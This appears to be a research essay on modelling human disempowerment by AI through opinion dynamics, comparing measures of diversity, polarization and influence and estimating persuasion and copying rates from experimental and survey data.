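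When both coefficients are below 1, state and society settle at a balance. Kavadar and colleagues show that they return to this balance very slowly as the product a₁₂a₂₁ approaches 1. In Bisin and Verdier's terms, the two powers are complements because both slopes are negative, and the limit of 1 is the same condition. Kavadar and colleagues describe one example as close to the threshold, but its coefficients are 0.48 and 0.55, so their product is only 0.26. A small disturbance there halves in about 2 units of time, compared with about 27 if both coefficients were 0.95.

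Sahoo's model of policy myopia has no variable for opinion either. The nearest equivalent is the amplification of whatever is attracting attention, which increases delegation to AI. Sahoo gives the direction of this effect but no formula for it. The two rates of decline come from studies of outsourcing and lost skills. Across the range of values Sahoo considers plausible, the point of no return comes after 8 to 50 years.

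Sahoo also compares the model with the United States federal budget, reporting that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper gives these amounts as 86% and 52% of total federal spending, which cannot be right for a budget of trillions of dollars. Even with the correct percentages, the figures would show how governments divide money between prevention and crises, and would be little evidence about delegation to AI.

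Only one of the three models follows individuals. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) places 2,500 agents on a grid. An agent adopts a neighbour's opinion with a probability equal to the share of the population that already holds it, but never returns to an opinion it has held before. Once per round, one agent invents a new opinion. The dominant opinion slowly loses supporters to many small ones until one of these quickly takes over.

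Jochim and Bornholdt do not derive a closed equation, though they note that in a well-mixed population an opinion with a share *C* would spread at a rate proportional to C²(1 − C). On the grid, opinions spread only along the borders between groups, so the number of changes falls roughly in a straight line once the borders start to shrink. They do compute an aggregate, the effective number of opinion groups:

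Φ = 1/Σp²,

where *p* is the share of each opinion. Two equal camps give a Φ of 2. It rises well before a takeover, so it works as an early warning in the model, and it requires no knowledge of the network.

They compared these takeovers with records of political violence. In China and the United States, violent periods clustered together, but in eleven European series the clustering was weak and mostly disappeared after they removed slow trends. Violence before the Chinese and American peaks rose roughly exponentially, as opinion changes do in the model. This is weak evidence, because lining up the peaks of any random series with some persistence produces a similar curve. After the peaks, only the Chinese data declined along the straight line that the model predicts.

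In this model, a regime is the dominant opinion. The model has no separate equation for the state, and no law or police force that affects which opinions spread. It therefore cannot represent a government that people have stopped believing in but can no longer remove.

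## Which aggregate should the economic and political equations use?

Most of the coupled models so far represented culture in the other equations as a single share of the population, such as the people who mitigate or the households that invest in clean energy. A model of disempowerment has to represent more, including votes, purchases, political deadlock and people's ability to organise. These depend on different features of opinion, so the choice of aggregate partly determines which kinds of disempowerment the model can show.

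### The candidates

Let opinions lie on a scale from −1 to 1, with the dominant source at 1, and let pᵢ be the share of people who hold opinion wᵢ.

Source alignment can be measured by the share *x* of people on the source's side of neutral, or by the average squared distance between people and the source. Opinion diversity is the chance that two random people differ, 1 − Σpᵢ², which equals 2*x*(1 − *x*) when there are two opinions. Diversity can also be measured by entropy, −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, which gives more weight to rare opinions, or by variance, which also depends on how far apart the opinions are.

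For polarization, Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed this measure in 1994:

P = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ^(1+α) pⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ|.

*P* adds up the distances between people, but the exponent α gives extra weight to people who share their opinion with many others. With α = 0, the extra weight disappears and *P* becomes the Gini index, which Esteban and Ray, in *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, define as the average distance between groups, weighted by their size. For a continuous spectrum, *Lectures on Economic Inequality* gives a theorem that four axioms imply this formula, with α between 0.25 and 1. Under one of these axioms, if a population has three clusters of opinion and each outer cluster contracts around its own centre, polarization must not fall, although the variance does.

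With opinions only at −1 and 1, and α = 1, *P* is exactly 2x(1 − x), so diversity and polarization are the same number. They separate when there are more opinions:

| | Half at −1, half at 1 | A fifth at each of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two people differ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Polarization (α = 1) | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The second population is more diverse by the first two measures and less polarized. Here variance changes in the same direction as polarization, although it is often used to measure diversity.

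The word "polarization" also has many meanings. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine:

| Sense | What increases it |
|---|---|
| Spread | A larger distance between the two most extreme people |
| Dispersion | A larger average distance from the mean |
| Coverage | More positions on the scale that nobody holds |
| Regionalization | More empty gaps between occupied positions |
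| Community fracturing | More groups |
| Distinctness | Less overlap between groups |
| Group divergence | A larger distance between the groups' average opinions |
| Group consensus | More agreement within each group |
| Size parity | Groups of more equal size |

For any two of these senses, one can rise while the other stays the same or falls. Polarization is the opposite of diversity in the sense of coverage, but close to a synonym in the sense of dispersion. *Measures of Polarization and Diversity* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2013) treats both words as descriptions of how opinions are distributed in a population. The 2017 paper doesn't count groups as polarized just because they don't talk to each other, since their opinions may be the same. The share of active links, ρ, therefore measures something that none of the nine senses includes.

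The last candidate describes content rather than opinion. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by people rather than AI systems.

### Three populations

Suppose the source is at 1 and promotes both a law and a product. In population A, 75% of people are at 1 and 25% at −1. In population B, the shares are reversed. In population C, everyone is at 0.5. Under one rule, the law passes if more than half of people are above 0. Under a stricter rule, it passes if more than half are above 0.8. Someone with opinion *w* spends a fraction (1 + w)/2 of a fixed budget on the product.

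| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean opinion | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Opinion diversity | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Polarization (α = 1) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Average squared distance from the source | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Simple majority | 75%: passes | 25%: fails | 100%: passes |
| Strong support | 75%: passes | 25%: fails | 0%: fails |
| Average demand | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

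Diversity, variance and polarization are the same in A and B, although under both rules the law passes in one and fails in the other. Any measure that treats the two sides alike also fails to distinguish A from B. The mean gives demand exactly, but it is the same in A and C, which have different outcomes under the stricter rule. The share above 0 determines whether the law passes by simple majority, but it overstates demand in C. C is the closest of the three to the source by squared distance, yet nobody in C supports the law strongly.

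The small errors that Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues report for two opinions are weak evidence about votes and thresholds, because opinion affected the environment only through an average in all four of the combinations they compared. In their climate model, for example, A and C would both cut emissions to a quarter of the baseline. The researchers also acknowledge that their error measure does not directly assess variance or extreme outcomes.

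### Four tests

The reduction methods described so far each place a demand on an aggregate. Combined, they give four tests:

1. The aggregate's present value, together with the economic and political variables, determines how it changes.
2. The economic and political equations need no other information about opinions.
3. If the economy or the state changes opinions in a way that matters later, the aggregate changes too.
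4. Someone can measure it.

The first two are the requirements from the opening section, but they allow a small error. The third is needed because the model loses a feedback loop if one of the loop's effects does not change the aggregate.

In the standing example, source alignment *x* passes the first test if everyone has the same rates. Diversity fails it because of the source. Write *D* for 2x(1 − x). Without a source, the equation for *x* in a large population implies

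dD/dt = a(1 − 2D),

so diversity determines its own future. With a source, dD/dt also depends on which side has the majority. If *a* and *b* are both 0.02, a population with 75% agreement and one with 25% agreement both have a *D* of 0.375. In the first it stays constant, while in the second it rises by 0.02 a week as the source wins people over. A modeller who tested diversity on a society without a dominant source would find a perfectly good state variable, and it would fail as soon as a dominant source appeared.

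Diversity also fails the third test. If the source gains money and raises agreement from 40% to 60%, the majority view changes but *D* stays at 0.48. The mean fails when an economic change pushes equal numbers of people in opposite directions.

The fourth test depends on the poll question as well as the aggregate. A poll that asks only whether people agree gives *x*, but not how many feel strongly. Measuring polarization requires answers on a scale and, for several of the nine senses, a definition of the groups.

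### Comparing matched populations

To check the first two tests, a modeller can use the method described earlier for healing and run the simulation from two very different populations with the same aggregates. Here the economic and political equations should be switched on, so that the modeller can compare the readouts and the slow variables as well as the aggregate. The differences should be small compared with both the error the modeller can tolerate and the variation between repeated runs. One passing pair is weak evidence, so the modeller should try several, including the pairs most likely to fail.

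Populations A and C form such a pair for the mean. Suppose people compromise with each other at *h* = 0.1, the source pulls on them at *b* = 0.02, they drift towards neutral at *a* = 0.02, and the noise ratio is 1, as in the spectrum model. The mean stays at 0.5 in both populations. The share above 0.8 starts at 75% in A and 0% in C. After ten weeks the two shares differ by only about 2 percentage points, and both settle at 34%, so the mean is enough for an economy that changes over years.

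Even here, the stricter law would pass in A in the first week and never pass in C. If the law were permanent, A and C would keep different institutions even though their opinions were nearly identical after ten weeks. The political equations therefore have to be running during the comparison.

Under a different set of rules, people don't influence each other, there is no drift or noise, and people heed the source only if it is within a distance of 1. In A, a quarter of the people are too far away to listen and the rest already agree, so nothing changes. In C, everyone moves towards the source. After 46 weeks they all pass 0.8, and strong support jumps from 0% to 100%. The mean fails both tests, whatever the healing period.

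When an aggregate fails, the modeller has to find another. If the agents are identical and well mixed, intuition about the main feedbacks is often enough. Helfmann and colleagues used a more automatic method, Diffusion Maps, on their simulated populations. They collected 20,000 states of each population and measured the distance between two states by counting the agents who differed. They then defined a random walk that mostly steps between similar states. The new aggregates are the patterns that this walk takes longest to even out, in order of importance.

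For ten agents in two blocks, the first aggregate was close to the total number of active agents, and the second described how they were split between the blocks. Finer structure depended on whether three particular agents were active. For 95 agents in four blocks, the method found four important aggregates. Helfmann and colleagues note that one could have guessed good aggregates in these examples, and that the method is more useful for real communities, which overlap. But it finds the main differences between population states, and these may not be the ones that affect laws or markets. For example, a few hundred legislators would hardly affect the aggregates found for a whole country.

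### Regulation and demand

Votes and purchases have a direction, so their equations need source alignment. If each person holds one of two opinions, *x* has its own equation and gives the vote and demand directly. If opinions lie on a spectrum, the mean is enough to calculate demand that rises in proportion to opinion. Calculating the vote also requires the shape of the distribution or a separate equation for the share of people above the threshold.

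The modeller also has to decide whose opinions to count. Bramson and colleagues cite figures showing that members of both parties in the United States Congress voted along party lines about 65% of the time from 1969 to 1976. From 2001 to 2004, Republicans did so 90% of the time and Democrats 85%. Research from the same period found that the general public's opinions had not moved apart on most issues. A single number for the country would hide this difference between Congress and the public, and the public's opinion would be the wrong input for an equation about what Congress passes.

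The human share of cultural production affects regulation and demand only indirectly, because it describes who makes the content, which could favour any side. An AI system can write exactly what its user wanted to argue, while human authors may repeat the source or, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, write for AI readers. The share can also fall while human culture grows. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but remain marginal within modern states.

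The human share, *c*, is therefore more useful as an economic variable that affects the source's rate of persuasion. Suppose *b* = 0.06(1 − *c*) and *a* = 0.02. If *c* falls from 90% to 50%, *b* rises from 0.006 to 0.03, and the level at which agreement settles rises from 62% to 80%. This assumes that all AI content promotes the same position. Many systems that disagree with each other would not act as one dominant source.

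### Finding and organising alternatives

To change course, a society needs people who can think of alternatives. If 75% of people agree with the source, a random group of ten contains at least one dissenter 94% of the time, compared with only 10% of the time at 99% agreement. This is the case for including diversity in the political equation, perhaps as the rate at which people propose new laws or institutions.

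But finding an alternative and organising around it call for different kinds of diversity. Suppose 25% of people reject the source's position. They might all support one alternative, or they might split evenly among 25 alternatives, each with 1% of the population. Entropy is 0.56 in the first case and 1.37 in the second. The second society has more ideas to choose from, but two random dissenters agree only 4% of the time, so they would find it harder to form a party. The chance that two random people differ is nearly the same in both societies, at 0.38 and 0.44. A modeller interested in organised resistance should track the size of the largest opposing group, because higher entropy could mean a weaker opposition.

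With two opinions, diversity is a function of *x*, so the model needs no new state variable, but with many opinions the modeller has to track the largest camps separately. The readout is also largely a guess, because it is unclear how many new proposals a more diverse society would make.

### Deadlock

Polarization affects whether opponents can compromise. Suppose people accept any law within 0.5 of their own position. If half are at −0.3 and half at 0.3, everyone accepts a law at 0. If the halves are at −1 and 1, no more than half will accept any one law. The share on the source's side and the chance that two people differ are both 50% in each case, but Esteban and Ray's polarization measure rises from 0.15 to 0.5.

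Other features of polarization can also cause deadlock. Bramson and colleagues quote the sociologists Paul DiMaggio, John Evans and Bethany Bryson, who hold that wide dispersion of opinion makes it harder to maintain a consensus in the centre. Bramson and colleagues add that groups whose members all think alike seem less likely to move towards common ground. They think the US legislature has become more polarized mainly in this way, because party discipline has grown more than the parties' positions have shifted.

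Research on ethnic conflict offers a rare example of a theory that specifies which aggregates a political outcome depends on. Esteban and Ray modelled groups that compete for resources, some shared by the whole group and others divided among its members. They found that the level of conflict depends approximately on a weighted average of polarization, the Gini index and fractionalization (the chance that two random people belong to different groups). The weights depend on how much of the resources is shared and how far members act for their group. *Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2011) tested this on data and found that these measures were significant correlates of conflict. Some earlier studies had found no robust link between conflict and fractionalization alone.

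The work shows that even one political outcome can require three aggregates, and that using the wrong one can hide a real effect. But a correlation doesn't establish a cause, and conflict between ethnic groups is very different from a dispute over AI policy.

The direction of the effect also depends on the law. Deadlock speeds up disempowerment if companies may use AI wherever no law forbids it, but slows it down if a public authority needs permission to hand decisions to AI. A political equation therefore needs to include what happens by default in a deadlock.

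### Agreement and influence

A more basic objection to all of these aggregates is that they measure agreement with a source, which can occur without disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. People may agree with a source because they have thought about the question, and they could still change their minds and thereby change the outcome.

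Let *v* again be the share of people who choose the source's position when they reconsider independently. Two societies with different rates can have identical opinions:

| | Society 1 | Society 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reconsideration, *a* | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source's persuasion, *b* | 0.02 | 0 |
| Reconsiderers who choose the source's position, *v* | 50% | 75% |
| Share who agree with the source | 75% | 75% |
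| Share who keep that position if the source switches sides | 25% | 75% |
| Share who agree if new evidence lowers *v* by 40 points | 55% | 35% |

Diversity and polarization are also the same in both societies. The last two rows show where opinions settle after a change. When the source switches sides, most people in Society 1 follow it, but it makes no difference in Society 2. A large change in people's own judgment overturns the majority only in Society 2.

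One remedy is an influence variable. Trace each person's opinion back through everyone it was copied from, until the chain reaches either the source or someone who reconsidered independently. The share *u* of opinions that started with the source follows

du/dt = b(1 − u) − au,

and settles at b/(a + b). Copying cancels out, as it does in the equation for *x*. The value is 0.5 in Society 1 and 0 in Society 2. The remainder, a/(a + b), measures how far agreement eventually moves when people's own judgment changes. In Society 1, a change of 40 points in *v* moves agreement by 20 points.

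Influence can change much more than agreement does. In the earlier loop where the source gains weight as people agree with it, settled agreement rises from 69% to 86% as the weight grows from 0.2 to 0.86, while the share of opinions that began with people's own reconsideration falls from 63% to 28%. A model that reported only agreement would make people's loss of influence look moderate.

Adding *u* costs little computation. If opinions settle quickly, it doesn't even need its own equation, because the coupled model already contains *a* and *b*. The main cost is in data. Both societies in the table follow

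dx/dt = 0.03 − 0.04x,

so even a perfect record of *x* could not tell them apart as long as the source and people's reasons stayed the same. The modeller needs to see what happens when the source changes its position or loses its audience, or needs evidence of where people got their opinions.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally exposed to the source. In the earlier population where only half the people hear the source, the true share without copying is a third, but the formula gives a half if we use the average *b*.

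People's influence on outcomes also depends on the state. For small changes, this influence is a/(a + b) times the slope of the readout, which is how much policy changes per unit change in opinion. If half of a change in people's judgment reaches public opinion and policy follows 80% of a change in opinion, their influence is 0.4. If policy later follows only 10%, their influence falls to 0.05, with no change in *x* or *u*. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a state, where people still vote but the main decisions no longer depend on them. The political equation therefore needs a slope that can change, because no aggregate of opinions can show this loss.

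For a first model with two opinions, the smallest reasonable choice is to keep *x* as the cultural state variable, calculate diversity from it, and report b/(a + b) and the slope of the political readout with it. The model needs more variables for polarization only if it includes compromise or deadlock.

The influence variable still depends on what counts as a person's own reasons. A source that persuades people with good evidence raises *b* just as a manipulative source does, and *u* may understate people's influence if the source adjusts its position to the public. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want. If values drift towards prevailing opinion at the slow rate used earlier, agreement in Society 1 rises from 75% to about 93% in a century. By then, of the people who reconsider independently, 86% choose the source's position, but b/(a + b) is still 0.5.

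## What data can set the cultural variable and its rates?

An opinion poll can give the current value of *x*, the share of people who agree with the dominant source. The rates are harder to obtain, because nobody can directly observe a population copying, reconsidering and giving in to a source. Researchers have to infer them from experiments, records of what people write, or changes in opinion over time.

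### What the proposed metrics measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest three measures of human influence over culture. None of them is *x*, because none records what people believe. They correspond to the rates instead:

| Proposed metric | Place in the standing example |
|---|---|
| Human and AI shares of widely consumed content | How often people meet the source, one factor in *b* |
| How common and how deep relationships with AI are | How *b* differs between people, and a lower *h* if AI replaces human company |
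| Changes in how culture passes from person to person | The copying rate *h* and the pattern of contacts |

Kulveit and colleagues also want tests of how well AI systems persuade. These would measure the other factor in *b*, the number of people a given amount of exposure converts.

Sahoo turns similar metrics into four indices: who produces culture, who selects what others see, whom people interact with, and how diverse AI output is. A weighted sum then gives each country one score. The separate indices would be more useful to a modeller than the score. With equal weights, the score stays the same if human production falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while human interaction rises from 0.6 to 0.8, although *b* and *h* have probably both risen. Sahoo offers no data for any of the indices.

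### Does AI make people's ideas more alike?

Randomised experiments suggest that AI makes people's work more alike, at least in writing. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who saw one AI-generated idea produced stories that resembled each other more than stories written without help. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalysed 293 of these stories with three language encoders and found the effect with each, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations.

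AI can also change the position people argue for. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people without a firm view may have relied on it more.

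Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts lie in the tree. Over the year, the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

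Qiu and colleagues then looked at three dates when a new version of a model replaced an older one. The new versions were trained on more recent human data, so a feedback loop between people and AI should make diversity turn downwards. Their main measure of diversity did so at all three dates. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. The measure also describes what people talk about with a chatbot, so two users who both ask about abortion add nothing to its diversity, even if they hold opposite views.

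Liu and Shu show that changes in text length can produce such a result. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservatives on the forum site Reddit began to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared. It used a common measure, the average similarity between numerical representations of the texts. The encoder that produced these representations scores longer texts as more similar regardless of content. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, which created an apparent break in the similarity trend. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the effect remained. The effect disappeared when they compared only comments of similar length. On two technical sites of the Stack Exchange network, answers became longer after ChatGPT, and the change in length alone reproduced an apparent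 loss of diversity.

Experiments therefore give good evidence that AI help makes texts more alike, but there is no reliable estimate of how much it has narrowed opinion in society. Style and opinion can also change separately. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises a study in which Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models made the writing more uniform while the core content stayed the same. The similarity of texts is therefore not a reliable stand-in for 2x(1 − x).

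### How far one conversation moves people

Persuasion experiments come closer to measuring *b*. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

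In the first two studies, AI raised agreement by about 14 points relative to the control group, while elite competitive debaters raised it by about 8. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching, so its strength seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

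For a model with two positions, the share of people who changed sides is more useful than the average shift of 14 points, which doesn't determine that share. After talking to AI, 48% of those who opposed a proposal supported it, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. Some opponents would also have switched after a neutral chat, and *b* should exclude them.

The setting favoured persuasion. Participants were paid volunteers, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the AI was instructed to persuade. The effect may be smaller without such instructions, but in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with AI shifted opinions even when the system had no explicit instruction to persuade. The size of the shift depended on the stance the AI took.

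Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals. AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate test, AI had raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation.

Earlier experiments give a second point on the curve. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller study of about 50 people, found that the difference in effect between a persuasive and a neutral chatbot was no smaller after two weeks than immediately after the conversation.

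### From an effect to a weekly rate

The source's rate *b* is the number of relevant conversations a person has per week, multiplied by the share of opponents whom one conversation converts. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that people have one such conversation a month and that it converts 5 in 100 of those who disagree. There are about 4.35 weeks in a month, so

b = 0.05/4.35 ≈ 0.0115 per week.

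With *a* = 0.02, agreement settles at (b + a/2)/(a + b), or about 68%, compared with 50% without the source.

A higher conversion rate changes the result considerably. AI converted 16.5 percentage points more opponents than the human persuaders did, and using that figure gives a *b* of 0.038 and a settled share of 83%, if the effect lasts as long as any other opinion. The number of conversations matters just as much. One conversation a week at the original 5% conversion rate gives a settled share of 86%. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure usually varies much more than persuasiveness does.

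The multiplication assumes that a tenth conversation works as well as the first. It may work less well, because the people who still disagree are the hardest to convince. Or it may work better, because people may come to trust the AI more. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which participants' agreement with the AI during conversations rose from 20.9% to 28.5%.

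The next table starts from the hypothetical 5% and changes one assumption at a time, except that the fifth row adds to the fourth.

| Hypothetical case | Settled share who agree |
|---|---|
| One source, *a* = 0.02 | 68% |
| People drop positions as fast as in the ten-month follow-up (*a* = 0.045) | 60% |
| People drop positions as fast as in the one-month follow-up (*a* = 0.22) | 52% |
| Opponents use the source only 36% as often | 59% |
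| The same, and a rival source reaches supporters 11% as often | 56% |
| Two opposed sources with half of the conversations each | 50% |

**Fading.** The two follow-ups imply very different rates. If the effect kept fading at its first-month rate, less than 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14%. The models and issues differed, so the comparison is rough. Part of the effect may fade within weeks while the rest lasts much longer, which a single rate *a* can't represent.

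These rates may also overstate how quickly a whole society would recover. Participants in an experiment return to friends who weren't in it. In the standing example, copying those friends helps undo the effect, so the gap between participants and the control group closes at a rate of a + b + h, where *b* is any exposure both groups have afterwards. If the source had persuaded the friends too, copying them would not reduce the effect on average. A fading rate of 0.045 could therefore mean that *a* is 0.045 and nobody copies, or that *a* is 0.02 and *h* is 0.025. Agreement settles at 60% in the first case and 68% in the second.

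**Selective use.** People tend to choose systems that share their politics. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. In the table, these figures are used for a left-leaning source, with conservatives as its opponents. If people choose based on a lasting political identity rather than their current opinion, the model needs a separate equation for each group.

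When two equally strong AI systems push opposite sides, agreement stays at 50%, the same as with no AI, so *x* does not shift. But 37% of opinions still began with an AI system, the same share as with a single system, so people have no more influence than they did with one.

Systems from different companies may not be separate sources either. Abdulhai and colleagues had models from three companies edit 86 essays written in 2021, and all the models moved the essays in the same direction. This result alone doesn't establish that systems also lean the same way on a political question, but if they do, their rates add up and the first row of the table applies again.

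### What a record of opinion cannot reveal

Fitting the equation for *x* to years of opinion polls doesn't generally avoid these conversions, because the equation contains only two combinations of rates, the speed a + b and the resting value. These two numbers determine *a* and *b* if people who reconsider are equally likely to choose either side, but not otherwise, as the two societies with identical opinions and different influence showed. If opinion has already settled, the record is a flat line, and the speed can't be estimated from it.

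The average does not depend on the copying rate *h*, because copying cancels out. The random fluctuations do in principle, but only through *h* divided by the effective population size. They are also small compared with polling error. Their standard deviation was about 0.1 percentage points in the well-mixed country of ten million considered earlier, while a poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 1.4 points when 75% agree.

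A shared outside cause creates the same ambiguity. A source with *b* = 0.0115 and *a* = 0.02 fits a rise in agreement from 50% to 68%, but a run of news that persuades 68% of those who reconsider fits it equally well, with *a* = 0.0315 and no source.

Outside causes have mimicked or preceded the effects that people attribute to AI. Liu and Shu chose 30 American political events and found that Reddit comments became more alike in the week of an event and the week after, because people were discussing the same subject. Left-wing and right-wing users of two forums also converged between 2019 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained software to guess scientists' native languages from their English. The software's score fell by 10 to 12 percentage points across three periods, but the largest drop coincided with the rise of neural machine translation,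 and the change after language models arrived was not statistically significant.

A break in the trend at the right date is not proof either. Liu and Shu simulated forums in which nothing happened in December 2022, but one group's comments got shorter during the first two years and then stayed the same length. A standard test still found a significant break in December 2022 in 55% of runs with the encoder from Liu's earlier study.

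### Data that would separate the rates

**Staggered exposure** means giving some people access to a source earlier than others, preferably at random. News that affects everyone equally then doesn't affect the comparison. With the hypothetical *b* of 0.0115, *a* = 0.02 and an even split at the start, exposing half of the population for ten weeks produces a gap of about 5 percentage points if nobody copies. If people copy across the two halves at *h* = 0.1, the gap is only about 3 points, because the unexposed half has also risen by about 1 point. Ignoring copying would therefore lead an analyst to underestimate *b*.

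The rise in the unexposed half contains information about *h*. To distinguish it from the effect of news, researchers would also need communities with no exposed members and little contact with the others.

**Panel surveys** collect answers from the same people repeatedly, so they record switches in both directions as well as the net change. In the standing example with *a* and *b* at 0.02, agreement stays at 75% whether people copy or not. Without copying, 0.75% of the population switches each way every week, compared with 2.6% when *h* = 0.1. The switching rates of the two sides add up to *a* + *b* + *h*. A record of average opinion gives *a* + *b*, and subtracting that from the sum leaves *h*. Careless answers also look like switches, so a panel needs at least three rounds to separate them from real changes of mind.

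*Talk2AI* (2026) is an early dataset of this kind. Each participant discussed one topic over four weeks with one of four AI models, assigned at random. The data can help estimate how effects build up with repetition. Comparing the four models only reveals differences between sources, so measuring *b* requires a group that talks to none of them.

**Contact data** record who hears from whom. In the running example, a person's chance of switching rises in a straight line with the share of their contacts who disagree, and the slope of that line is *h*. If the relationship curves upwards instead, people need several disagreeing contacts to change their minds, and the population may be able to lock in to one majority. The same records would also give the share of active links and the effective population size. But friends often resemble each other because they chose each other or read the same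 things, so contact data work best when combined with randomised exposure.

Companies that run chatbots and social platforms already hold much of this information. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run randomised trials with their own users, and suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for a random group of volunteers.
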